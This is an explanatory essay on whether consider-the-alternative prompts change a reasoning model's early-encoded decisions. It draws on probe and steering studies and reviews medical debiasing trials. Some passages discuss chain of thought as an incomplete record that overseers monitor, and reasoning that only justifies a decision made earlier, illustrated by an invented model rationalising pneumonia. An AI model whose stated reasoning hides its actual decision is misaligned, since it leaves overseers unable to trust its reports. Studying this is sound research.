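# Do prompts to consider alternatives change a reasoning model's early commitments?

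## What would it mean for a prompt to change an early commitment?

A consider-the-alternative prompt is an instruction to name other possible answers, argue the opposite, or ask how a first answer could be wrong. Medical teachers have given doctors such instructions for decades, because doctors sometimes settle on a diagnosis too soon. Users and researchers now give them to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

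A model may not be more open to changing its decision just because its chain of thought is longer and considers more rival answers. For some choices, such as whether to call a tool, researchers can predict what a model will do from its internal activity before it writes any reasoning. The extra deliberation might have changed that early decision, or it might have left it as it was.

### How a reasoning model produces text

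A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens and produces one more, the software appends that token to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_k is the text so far, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". The user's input is S_0. The chain of thought and the final answer both come out of this loop, and nothing in the mechanism changes when the model passes from one to the other.

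Levy and colleagues compare a model writing reasoning tokens to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word, so anything they need later has to be on the board. The board may still not show all the work, because the person might do several sums mentally and write down only the result, or use private abbreviations. On this view, reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next but don't necessarily describe the computation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* about what a reader can learn from the text. They argue that sufficiently hard tasks force a model to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand it. But they too call it an incomplete record. On either account,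 a decision could form within a single step and appear in the text later or not at all.

Inside a step, the model computes activations, the values that flow through its layers for the particular text it is processing. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) contrasts them with the weights, which are set during training and stay fixed once the model is in use. An early-encoded decision is a final answer or action that an observer can predict from the activations before or near the start of the chain of thought.

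### Probes and steering

The usual instrument for such predictions is a probe: a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the final answer, from a model's activations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, built theirs by letting models work through many requests, recording the activations just before the first reasoning token, and labelling each recording with what the model went on to do (call a tool, or not). They then fitted a logistic regression,

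ŷ = σ(wᵀx)

where x is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights, and σ a function that squeezes the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. They counted a value of 0.5 or more as a prediction that the model would call the tool. The probe in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) is simpler still. It takes the average activations for questions that the model ended up answering "yes", subtracts the average for those it answered "no", and scores a new question by how closely its activations point along that difference. The reading comes from the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:".

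Researchers often summarise a probe's performance as an AUC, a score for how well it separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The label in these experiments is the answer the model gives, not the correct answer, so a probe can score very well on a model that is usually wrong.

A probe that reads activations before the reasoning measures what was available at the outset, but one that reads them at the end may only pick up what the model has just written. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out this risk explicitly, noting that agreement between a late probe and the stated explanation does not prove that the stated reason existed beforehand.

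Even an early and accurate probe shows only that information about the answer is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers use steering, adding a chosen direction to the activations and checking whether behaviour changes. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activations before a tool call and subtracted the average when no call followed to get a direction v. They then replaced the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simpler example. Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the word "rabbit" was already active internally before the second line began. When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" component, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer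 rhymed. Levine describes steering as often brittle and unreliable, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a direction.

An early commitment is a decision that a model encodes early, that influences its final answer, and that resists later reasons against it. Suppose a model leans towards pneumonia before it reasons and ends with pneumonia because nothing in the case counts against it. The model was not committed to that answer, even though the answer was predictable early, if a strong contrary finding halfway through would have made it switch.

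### Premature closure and the prompts against it

In medicine, settling too soon is called premature closure, which means accepting a conclusion before checking it adequately and cutting short the search for alternatives. Definitions differ slightly in emphasis. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2019), in *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic*, emphasize that the doctor stops generating diagnoses before fully verifying one, while the review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* emphasizes accepting a conclusion without enough information.

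Chew and colleagues describe diagnosis as two steps that feed back into each other. Hypothesis generation is fast and works mostly by matching the patient to remembered patterns. Hypothesis evaluation is slower and weighs the competing diagnoses. Forming an early hypothesis is therefore a normal part of competent diagnosis, and the problem is ending evaluation too soon. According to *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, closure is a consequence of doctors' confidence in an early hypothesis already skewed by misleading information, rather than a bias itself. If that is right, a remedy has to change that confidence, and extra reflection that doesn't may achieve little.

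These prompts are generally short. The checklist that Chew and colleagues studied includes the questions "What if I am wrong? What else?" In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asks a language model "Could you be wrong?" after it has answered, and traces the question to older methods for people. One of these is the pre-mortem, in which the decision-maker supposes that a decision has turned out badly and asks why. *Think²* (2026) uses a longer prompt that shows the model its previous answer and lists five steps, including "Re-evaluate your initial choice."

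These differ more than they appear to. The step just before that one in *Think²* asks the model why the other options might be distractors, which is close to asking it to defend its first answer. Many prompts also combine an expression of doubt with a plain instruction to check the work. Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi (2026) point out in *DoubtBench* that when such a prompt raises accuracy, nobody can tell which part was responsible, so they test the two separately.

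### Four things a prompt might change

A prompt to consider alternatives could change the model's early-encoded decision, the alternatives it mentions, its final answer, or the length of its reasoning. The last three are visible in the output, but checking the early-encoded decision requires access to the model's activations.

In an invented case, a 29-year-old man has chest discomfort, a temperature of 38.7 °C, heavy sweating, a fast pulse and wide pupils. His lungs sound clear and he has no cough. The correct diagnosis is cocaine-induced myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, which Chew and colleagues use as their example of a diagnosis that a doctor may miss by not learning about drug use. Nobody has asked him about drugs. A model reads the notes twice, once as they stand and once with an added instruction to consider what else could explain the findings.

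| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's probability for pneumonia, before any reasoning | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Alternatives mentioned | none | pulmonary embolism; cocaine-induced ischaemia |
| Final answer | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Length of reasoning | 90 tokens | 410 tokens |

With the instruction, the model's text mentions a clot in the lung but dismisses it because the legs are not swollen, then mentions cocaine but dismisses it because the notes don't mention drug use. It then returns to pneumonia. The missing history should have prompted a question about drug use, but it was used as a reason to dismiss cocaine, the right diagnosis. A reader who counted alternatives or tokens would record a large improvement, even though the patient would still get the same wrong treatment.

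In the top row of the table, the probability could also have fallen from 0.92 to 0.60 with every word of the output unchanged. The instruction would then have weakened the early decision without reversing it. Esakkiraja and colleagues report a real case in which longer reasoning did not change the action, though they used steering instead of a prompt. When they steered a model away from calling a weather tool, it wrote a much longer chain of thought, partly about whether the Mexican state of Quintana Roo counts as a city, and then made the same call.

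A change of final answer is a correction if it replaces a wrong first answer with a right one, and a backfire if it does the reverse. If the man had really had pneumonia, keeping the first answer would have been correct, and a prompt that made the model change it would have done harm.

The final answer can also change while the early decision does not. The model might start out favoring pneumonia as strongly as before, then consider the wide pupils while reasoning and switch. So a prompt can change an early commitment either by altering which answer the model encodes at the start or by making the model abandon that answer when the evidence contradicts it. The patient benefits equally from either, but a probe applied before the reasoning would detect only the change at the start.

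### Where the instruction stands

A prompt can affect an early decision only if it comes before that decision, because in the models at issue the computation at each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much order matters in multiple-choice reading tests. They gave 21 models the same passage, question and options in two orders. Accuracy was 14.72 percentage points higher on average when the passage came first than when it came last. With the passage last, the models computed their representations of the options without it, and accuracy was nearly the same as with no passage at all. Computation at later tokens can use those earlier representations but cannot update them.

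If an instruction to consider alternatives comes before the case, it can thus affect how the model processes every finding. If it comes after the case but before the reasoning, the model has already processed the findings without it. The early decision can still shift, though, because probes measure it at the last token of the prompt, which has access to everything before it. Ok and Lee studied passages of evidence, not instructions, so extending their result to instructions is an inference from the shared mechanism.

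Reasoning also reduces the effect of order. The gap in Ok and Lee's tests shrank to 7.47 points when the models reasoned step by step, since the reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the entire prompt so that each part could draw on every other, and found that this helped less often when models reasoned. Repetition significantly improved 47 of 70 combinations of model and test without reasoning, but only 5 of 28 with it. For a reasoning model, it may matter fairly little whether the instruction comes just before or just after the question.

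An instruction given after a model's first answer cannot change the activations that preceded that answer. The early decision has already influenced the answer, which is now part of the text the model continues from. Asking "Could you be wrong?" can still lead the model to revise its answer, perhaps very well, but experiments with such follow-up questions measure only revision. Testing whether the early decision itself changes requires an instruction given before the reasoning begins, and even then the model may not act on it until several hundred tokens later.

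### Three hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the prompt changes the final answer by changing the decision the model encodes early, or by weakening that decision's influence on the answer. If so, adding the prompt should, in at least some cases, shift the reading of a probe applied before the reasoning, or it should make the model respond more readily to contrary findings.

A rival hypothesis is that the prompt only lengthens the justification. The model would list alternatives and reasons to reject them, then give the answer it was already going to give. Ahuja and colleagues allow for a milder version of this, noting that wording may change output length or visible uncertainty without affecting correctness. Extra length might also improve an answer by itself, because more tokens give the model more room to compute. Separating the effect of considering alternatives from the effect of length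 requires a comparison prompt that produces about as much extra text without asking for alternatives. *DoubtBench* has no such control, and its six models are small and weren't trained as reasoning models.

The prompt may also do either, depending on the task and on what the model knows. Tasks differ in how early the answer is available. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), two small models solving maths word problems had to answer after their first reasoning step. On the problems they eventually got right, that early answer was correct less than 5% of the time. In *Why2Speak*, a probe for a model's decision stayed at an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 through three-quarters of the reasoning, no better than a prediction from the text alone, and reached 0.976 only at the end. If a model has made no early decision, a prompt can't change one, though it may still affect the decision that forms later.

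Whether a prompt changes an early commitment could depend as much on what the model knows as on the task. Hills argues for asking "could you be wrong?" because models hold counter-arguments and contrary evidence that they don't use until prompted. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* emphasizes lack of knowledge as a source of susceptibility to bias, whereas much of the literature attributes it to faulty reasoning strategies. A reminder might be enough for a model that has learned to connect fever, sweating and wide pupils with cocaine, but a model that never learned the connection could list many alternatives without reaching the diagnosis.

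## Does telling doctors to doubt their first diagnosis change it?

Medicine has long had sayings about keeping an open mind, but the experimental evidence for considering alternatives came from psychology. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that people make several errors in social judgement because they fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this on 150 participants in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they check a first impression of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The fairness instruction is a rough control for effort, because it also gave people a reason to try harder but nothing specific to think about.

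### The price of an old Opel

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the method outside the laboratory. They studied anchoring, in which a number that people have just considered pulls their own estimate towards it. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the trade, and told each one he thought it should sell for about 2,800 or about 5,000 German marks. He asked whether that was too high or too low, and then what they thought the car was worth. Before half of them gave their estimate, he also told them that a friend had called the high figure too high (or the low one too low), and asked, "What would you say argues against this price?"

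| Price the experimenter suggested | Average estimate without the extra question | Average estimate with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

The question cut the gap by two-thirds, whereas prizes for accuracy and explicit warnings about the anchor had not helped in earlier experiments. Mussweiler and colleagues argue that a suggested price makes people recall facts that fit it, and that people then base their estimates on whatever they recall most easily. They think asking for counter-arguments helps by making other facts easier to recall. Among the experts who heard the high price, those who listed more objections tended to give lower estimates, though the correlation was modest (−0.39) and just missed the usual threshold for significance.

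In their second experiment, thirty-one students estimated probabilities, such as the chance that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election, after comparing each with a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%. Some then listed three arguments for the outcome and others listed three against. The arguments moved the estimates in the direction argued for, but the anchor's effect did not shrink significantly. With about ten people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction. If the arguments really did shift the estimates without weakening the anchor's effect, listing them helps only when the first judgement was off in the opposite direction. The authors warn in a note that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgement.

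A doctor has a harder task than the car experts, because the experimenter told the experts whether the suggested price was supposedly too high or too low, and a doctor gets no such hint. A price estimate can also shift by a few hundred marks, but a doctor has to choose between distinct diagnoses and can become less confident in one without switching to another.

### Croskerry's forcing strategies

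In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry, a Canadian professor who works on medical education, argued that cognitive errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments and are "highly preventable". He proposed teaching emergency clinicians metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, through cognitive forcing strategies. These are rules or checklists that make clinicians pause and look for a known kind of reasoning error. Some rules would apply generally, while others would guard against one familiar mistake. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on a hand X-ray might have to look for another. Croskerry thought that teaching these strategies could "inoculate" practising clinicians and trainees against diagnostic error.

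Ten years later he was more guarded. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, call debiasing "an inexact science" and accept that awareness of bias doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects for it. A clinician may suspect a bias in a particular case and still be "unable to shake the conviction" behind the judgement. They also rank remedies by forcefulness. Removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards makes one fatal mistake impossible. A cognitive forcing strategy is much weaker because it works only if the clinician consciously applies it, and a doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has little reason to do so.

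### Timing premature closure

Researchers long inferred premature closure from its results, such as an incomplete list of problems. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe it directly by measuring how long students spent reading. If a misleading early clue makes students settle on a diagnosis, they should read the rest of the case faster. If the clue instead makes them weigh competing diagnoses, they should read more slowly.

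Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 written cases. A third of the cases had no distracting finding, a third had one at the start and a third had one at the end. For example, one patient with liver cirrhosis had previously had surgery for prostate cancer, which could tempt students to diagnose a recurrence of the cancer.

| | No distracting finding | Finding at the start | Finding at the end |
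|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Errors that matched the distracting finding | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Reading time per word (seconds) | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.463 |

An early distracting finding cut accuracy by more than half, and students read those cases about 11% faster. That fits premature closure and counts against the idea that diagnoses compete. But Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern if students kept reading mainly to confirm the diagnosis they already had. They had also told students to work as quickly as possible and that "the first impression is often correct", which may have increased the effect.

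Students made nearly as many matching errors when the distracting finding came late in the case, but they didn't spend significantly more or less time reading these cases than those with no distracting finding. So a student could be misled by the finding without rushing the rest of the case, and an instruction to keep looking would address only some of these mistakes.

Long deliberation is also weak evidence that a doctor reconsidered. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, point out that doctors who deliberate for a long time and keep their diagnosis may be trying to justify their first impression. They criticise an experiment on diagnoses suggested by patients because the researchers never recorded what the doctors suspected before they heard the suggestion. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether the suggestion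 changed a doctor's first idea or supplied it.

### Training, checklists and lists

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested Croskerry's proposal on final-year medical students at McMaster University in Canada. At the start of a four-week emergency rotation, 145 students attended a 90-minute seminar modelled on his approach. It covered the errors of stopping the search after finding one diagnosis and of choosing a common diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. The students practised catching both errors on sample cases. Another 46 students, on later rotations, had 90 minutes of private study instead.

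More than three weeks later, both groups worked through six test cases in their final exam. Two cases had a second diagnosis, such as a dislocated finger joint on an X-ray that also showed a broken bone in the hand. Of the trained students, 52% searched for it, compared with 48% of the untrained students. In two other cases, the common diagnosis was wrong, and 45% of each group found the correct, uncommon one. The last two cases looked as if they might have a second diagnosis but didn't, and 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained students reported one anyway. None of these differences was statistically significant.

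That last pair of cases was a good precaution. Students in both groups named a second diagnosis at least as readily when none existed as when one did, so they weren't telling the two situations apart. If Sherbino and colleagues had counted only how often students kept searching, they would have scored these incorrect second diagnoses as successes.

The effect of a seminar may fade in three weeks. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) instead gave the reminder alongside each case. Users of their checklist, SLOW, consider whether they are sure, what is lacking, what the opposite would be and what the worst case is. The researchers recruited medical students and doctors online, randomly assigned them to work with or without the checklist, and gave them ten cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. The software required the SLOW group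 to complete the checklist for each case before moving on.

The SLOW group got 2.8 cases right on average, and the control group got 3.1. The checklist didn't reliably slow people down. Its users took 1,472 seconds in total and the control group took 1,359, a difference of about 11 seconds a case that could easily be chance.

Neither experiment shows what happens to the alternatives once a doctor has thought of them. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) come closer in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. They gave 90 medical students in Berlin six simulated patients with shortness of breath and let them choose from 30 diagnostic tests. One group had to write down every diagnosis they considered along the way and rank the list before giving a final answer. A control group gave only the final answer.

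Students given the instruction listed an average of 3.7 diagnoses per patient, and 69% of the lists included the right one. Their final answer was right 53% of the time, against 49% for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In at least 16% of cases, a student wrote down the right diagnosis but chose another. The control students kept no lists, so the study can't show whether the instruction led students to think of more diagnoses or only to write down the ones they would have thought of anyway.

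Some students also received a printed list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness. When the list included the right diagnosis, accuracy rose to 75%. When it didn't, accuracy was 43%, slightly but not significantly below the control group's. The list helped by naming the right diagnosis, which a general instruction to consider alternatives doesn't do.

### A second look

All these experiments compare the final answers of different groups. A trained student who gives the right diagnosis may never have held a wrong one, so the comparison can't show directly whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers can see this directly by asking the same doctors for their diagnosis twice.

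Forty-seven residents (doctors in specialist training) diagnosed 16 written cases in about 26 minutes. The researchers then asked them to reconsider every diagnosis and all the evidence, and to confirm or change each answer. Half could reread the full case, while the others saw only the main complaint and a photograph of the patient.

The residents changed 60 of 745 diagnoses, or 8%. Their mean score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2, a statistically significant increase that made almost no practical difference. The number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 to 322.

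The doctors had some sense of where they had gone wrong. The diagnoses they changed had initially averaged 0.64 points, compared with 1.25 for the ones they kept. The changes raised the 0.64 average to 0.90. But they changed only 28 of the 158 diagnoses that were completely wrong. They also changed six that had been fully right, and those lost about 0.8 points each. Residents who could reread the full case changed more answers without becoming more accurate.

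The residents spent 97 seconds on a case the first time and 17 seconds the second, so the experiment tested the effect of asking doctors to reflect rather than the effect of careful reflection. Doctors who felt they already had the answer mostly declined to reflect.

### How good are the excuses?

These trials are small. Sherbino and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, so they could easily have missed one of five or ten. They didn't assign students at random, and they note that the control group did slightly worse on some measures, so the advice may have a modest benefit.

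O'Sullivan and Schofield wanted about 168 participants but ended up with 76 out of 300 recruits, because most of the others quit after a question or two or typed nonsense. They had hoped for a 10% improvement, which on ten cases means one more right answer, or half of one if the 10% is relative to the expected score of five. Even with this smaller sample, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded both, running from 0.94 fewer right answers to 0.45 more. The dropout weakens this conclusion, since people who finish a tedious online test may differ from those who don't. They also remark that doctors who won't engage with a checklist at home may not use it on a busy ward.

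There is little evidence so far that forcing strategies work better for experienced doctors than for students. The strategies target fast, intuitive recognition, and Sherbino and colleagues suggest that novices may not rely on it much, in which case experts would benefit more. But O'Sullivan and Schofield included doctors of all grades and found that error rates didn't vary with seniority. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which emergency physicians and residents were no more accurate when they worked slowly and without interruptions. In another, residents told to slow down took longer and did no better.

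Some training has helped, however. Hartigan and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which mental health professionals learned about the reasoning errors that affect the diagnosis of bipolar disorder in children. They then made fewer errors in written cases than professionals without the training. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) describes a quasi-experiment by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students who had learned about biases and debiasing did significantly better than a control group on five cases with common biases built in. The randomised trial covered only one disorder, though, and such narrow training may teach people about the disorder as well as about their own reasoning.

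The complaint about written cases is the hardest to answer. Hartigan and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from small, single-centre studies of trainees in laboratory settings, and the review *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) says the same of cognitive research on diagnosis in general. In practice, a doctor can ask the patient another question or hear a colleague's objection. Martínez and Martínez think such encounters might interrupt biased reasoning in a way that written cases can't, but they also think fatigue and time pressure could make real practice worse.

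The problem also occurs outside written cases. In the simulator trial *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (2021), 92% of medical students given no prior diagnosis reached the right one. Among those given a wrong diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, 27% did, and 60% gave pulmonary embolism as their final answer. The researchers did not test a remedy, so whether the advice works better at a bedside than on a screen remains unknown.

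Given these limitations, general advice quite possibly has a small benefit, and specific training may do more. But the protection Croskerry hoped for in 2003 should have been visible even in trials like these.

### Thinking that feels better

O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 students and doctors in Edinburgh, who reasoned aloud through the same kind of case. Most used the SLOW checklist and liked it. They felt that it made them more thoughtful and accurate, and the researchers agreed that their reasoning had improved. Many started over and reframed the problem, often with better results. But people rarely changed their minds once they had answered, and did so only slightly more often with the checklist.

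The interviews and the trial may differ because speaking aloud to an interviewer makes people more careful, or because the online participants clicked through the checklist without reading it. The first author also knew some of the interviewees, and the authors say they worry about their own confirmation bias. But the two results may both be true. An interviewee who considers the opposite, finds an objection and answers it has done some real thinking, and will probably feel it was worthwhile even if they keep their first diagnosis.

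Some interviewees who kept a wrong diagnosis still made a safer plan for the patient, with precautions in case they were mistaken. A score that counts only correct diagnoses leaves out this benefit, which could matter a good deal to a patient.

In the Berlin experiment, students given a printed list of diagnoses rated their confidence about ten points higher than the control group did, on a scale from 10 to 100. The increase was about the same whether or not the list contained the right answer. Students who only wrote their own lists were about six points more confident than the control group, but that difference could be due to chance. An exercise meant to create doubt may therefore increase confidence instead, perhaps because doctors who have considered and rejected several alternatives feel justified in trusting the diagnosis that remains.

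Teachers and researchers disagree about the evidence also partly because studies measure different outcomes, some of which are easier to improve than others. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, presents a lecture for emergency residents and judges the research mixed but tending to show a benefit "over a variety of outcome measures". Hartigan and colleagues describe a course that made residents better at recognising biases, but whether they made fewer errors was not checked. They also describe a workshop after which emergency teachers rated their own debiasing skills more highly. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* (2026) still recommends slowing down and considering alternatives, and credits the approach to O'Sullivan and Schofield, whose own trial found no gain in accuracy.

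Attention to particular findings seems to help doctors abandon a wrong diagnosis. In the eye-tracking experiment *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* (2024), residents read cases that came with a suggested diagnosis, which was sometimes wrong. Those who overturned a wrong suggestion had looked longer and more often at the findings that pointed to the right answer. Time spent on the findings that fitted the wrong suggestion made no difference. The residents may have looked longer because they already had doubts, so this doesn't prove that looking changed their minds. Still, it suggests asking doctors to go back to specific findings instead of only asking them to think again. Structured reflection does this by making them list the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

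## When does structured reflection improve a diagnosis?

In structured reflection, a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis through a series of written tasks about one patient. Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who study medical education in Rotterdam, developed the method with colleagues and called it "deliberate reflection". Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022) describe its steps in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*. The doctor reads the case and writes down a first diagnosis. The doctor then returns to the case and lists the findings that support that diagnosis, the findings that count against it, and the findings that should be there if it were true but are absent. Next, the doctor names an alternative diagnosis, makes the same three lists for it, and repeats this for a third. Finally, the doctor ranks the diagnoses by likelihood and gives the most likely one as the final answer.

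For the invented man with a fever and wide pupils, whom the model diagnosed with pneumonia, the lists might look like this:

| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | fever, fast pulse, chest discomfort | clear lungs, wide pupils | cough |
| Pulmonary embolism | fast pulse, chest discomfort | wide pupils | swollen leg |
| Cocaine-induced ischaemia | fever, fast pulse, chest discomfort, sweating, wide pupils | none | history of drug use |

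A bare list of alternatives would contain the same three diagnoses. The table also shows that the wide pupils fit only one of them, and the doctor can see from its last entry what to ask next. A doctor could still dismiss cocaine because the drug history is missing, as the model did. A doctor who didn't know that cocaine widens the pupils would leave that finding out of the third row, and might well keep pneumonia on top.

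### Misled by a recent case

Some of the best evidence for the procedure comes from experiments designed to mislead doctors. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) concerns availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely a diagnosis is because it comes easily to mind. Thirty-six internal medicine residents in Rotterdam first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases quickly and intuitively. Four of these resembled cases they had just seen but had different diagnoses. Finally, the residents reconsidered those four using structured reflection.

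The second-year residents were biased toward diagnoses they had recently met, giving the earlier diagnosis twice as often in those cases. Out of a possible 4 points, they scored 1.55 on the lookalike cases and 2.19 on the others. Reflection raised their score on the lookalikes to 2.03, which closed three-quarters of the gap. The first-year residents showed no such bias and did better on the lookalikes than on the other cases. Reflection helped them too, from 2.03 to 2.31, so it seems to do something more general than undo one bias. But the experiment compares each resident's quick answer with the same resident's later one, so some of the gain could have come from reading the case a second time.

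Reading about a disease can cause the same kind of bias as seeing a recent patient. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases, and six hours later they diagnosed cases in what looked like an unrelated study. They scored an average of 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other. Kuhn and colleagues count this among the situations in which reflection has helped.

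In another experiment, described in the review *From Classroom to Clinic*, 79 third-year residents diagnosed written cases that came with a referring doctor's diagnosis. Reflection reduced the share of misleading diagnoses they confirmed from 25.9% to 17.6%. When the referring doctor's diagnosis was correct, reflection raised their accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0%. The second result is more informative, because reflection would have lowered that figure if it had only made the residents distrust the referral.

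### The average effect

Pooled results are positive but modest. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 participants. It pooled those on guided reflection, another name for this family of procedures, and estimated an effect size of 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.52. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) examined more broadly whether reasoning tools that doctors could use at work make them more accurate. It estimated an effect of 0.20 from 26 studies, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.29.

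Their measure, Hedges' g, expresses a difference between groups in units of the spread of individual scores:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average scores with and without the tool, s is the standard deviation within the groups, and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. If scores follow a bell curve, the average user of a tool scores higher than about 58% of people without one when g is 0.20, and about 65% when g is 0.38. In a test where the standard deviation is 26 percentage points, a g of 0.20 equals about five percentage points of accuracy.

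The results behind this average varied considerably between studies. Staal and colleagues began with 29 studies and 2,732 participants and obtained an I² of 70%, meaning that about 70% of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce. Without the three studies that let people train with the tool before measuring its effect, I² fell to 38%, so practice with a tool may change its effect. The researchers found no significant differences between subgroups, so their average gives a hospital little help in choosing a tool or deciding who should use it.

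The two estimates needn't conflict. Staal and colleagues included many kinds of tool, and reflection may be better than most. Prakash and colleagues also included no studies published after 2016, so their review missed two later, fairly large trials with less encouraging results.

### Three chances instead of one

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, had reason to expect a benefit from guided reflection, because an earlier review by Lambe and others had judged it the most consistently successful method of its kind. They gave 186 fourth- and fifth-year students in Ireland an hour to diagnose four written cases. A control group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other students filled in a reflection table, with two alternatives in the short version and six in the long one.

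| Share of cases | Control | Two alternatives | Six alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Final diagnosis correct | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The final diagnoses were no better than the control group's, despite the apparently large success in the middle row. In more than a quarter of cases, students in the reflection groups wrote down the right diagnosis but did not give it as their final answer.

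Much of the rise in the middle row could occur even if reflection did nothing. A control student had one chance to name the right diagnosis, while a student with two alternatives had three. Suppose that a first diagnosis is right with probability p. Suppose also that a student whose first diagnosis is wrong picks k alternatives blindly from m remaining candidates, one of which is right. The right diagnosis then appears somewhere on the list with probability

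p + (1 − p) × k/m

With p = 0.47, two alternatives and, say, five candidates, that comes to 0.68, close to what the short version achieved. Students who picked this way would have learned nothing about the patient and have no better basis for a final choice. Lambe and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and add that control students may have thought of other diagnoses but had nowhere to write them. The long version asked for more alternatives, and students came up with about three on average, but their lists contained the right diagnosis hardly more often.

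The students kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. Of the 70 changes, 30 were from wrong to right and 40 were from right to wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The count includes no changes from one wrong diagnosis to another. It would be odd if there were none, so the students may have changed their minds somewhat more often than the count suggests.

*Dual Process Interventions for Diagnostic Reasoning Among Medical Students and Junior Doctors* (Lambe, 2018), the doctoral thesis that includes this trial, reports each case separately. For the patient with appendicitis, about nine in ten lists included appendicitis, yet 14 of the 20 changes were away from it. For a patient with Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, 10 of 17 changes were corrections. There were too few changes to tell why the cases differed.

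The case-by-case figures suggest that reflection did less harm than the averages imply. Some students ran out of time or left blanks, and the published averages match the case-by-case figures only if unanswered cases were counted as wrong. When students gave a final diagnosis, it was right about 46% of the time with the short version, 45% with the long version and 47% in the control group. The exercise probably made little difference to these students. But the trial could have missed a real gain of five points, the size that Staal and colleagues' average would imply here, because Lambe and colleagues planned it to detect a medium-sized effect.

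They had also worried that a student who struggled to think of six alternatives would conclude that few good ones existed and become surer of the first diagnosis. But confidence changed by only about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale, whichever version the students used.

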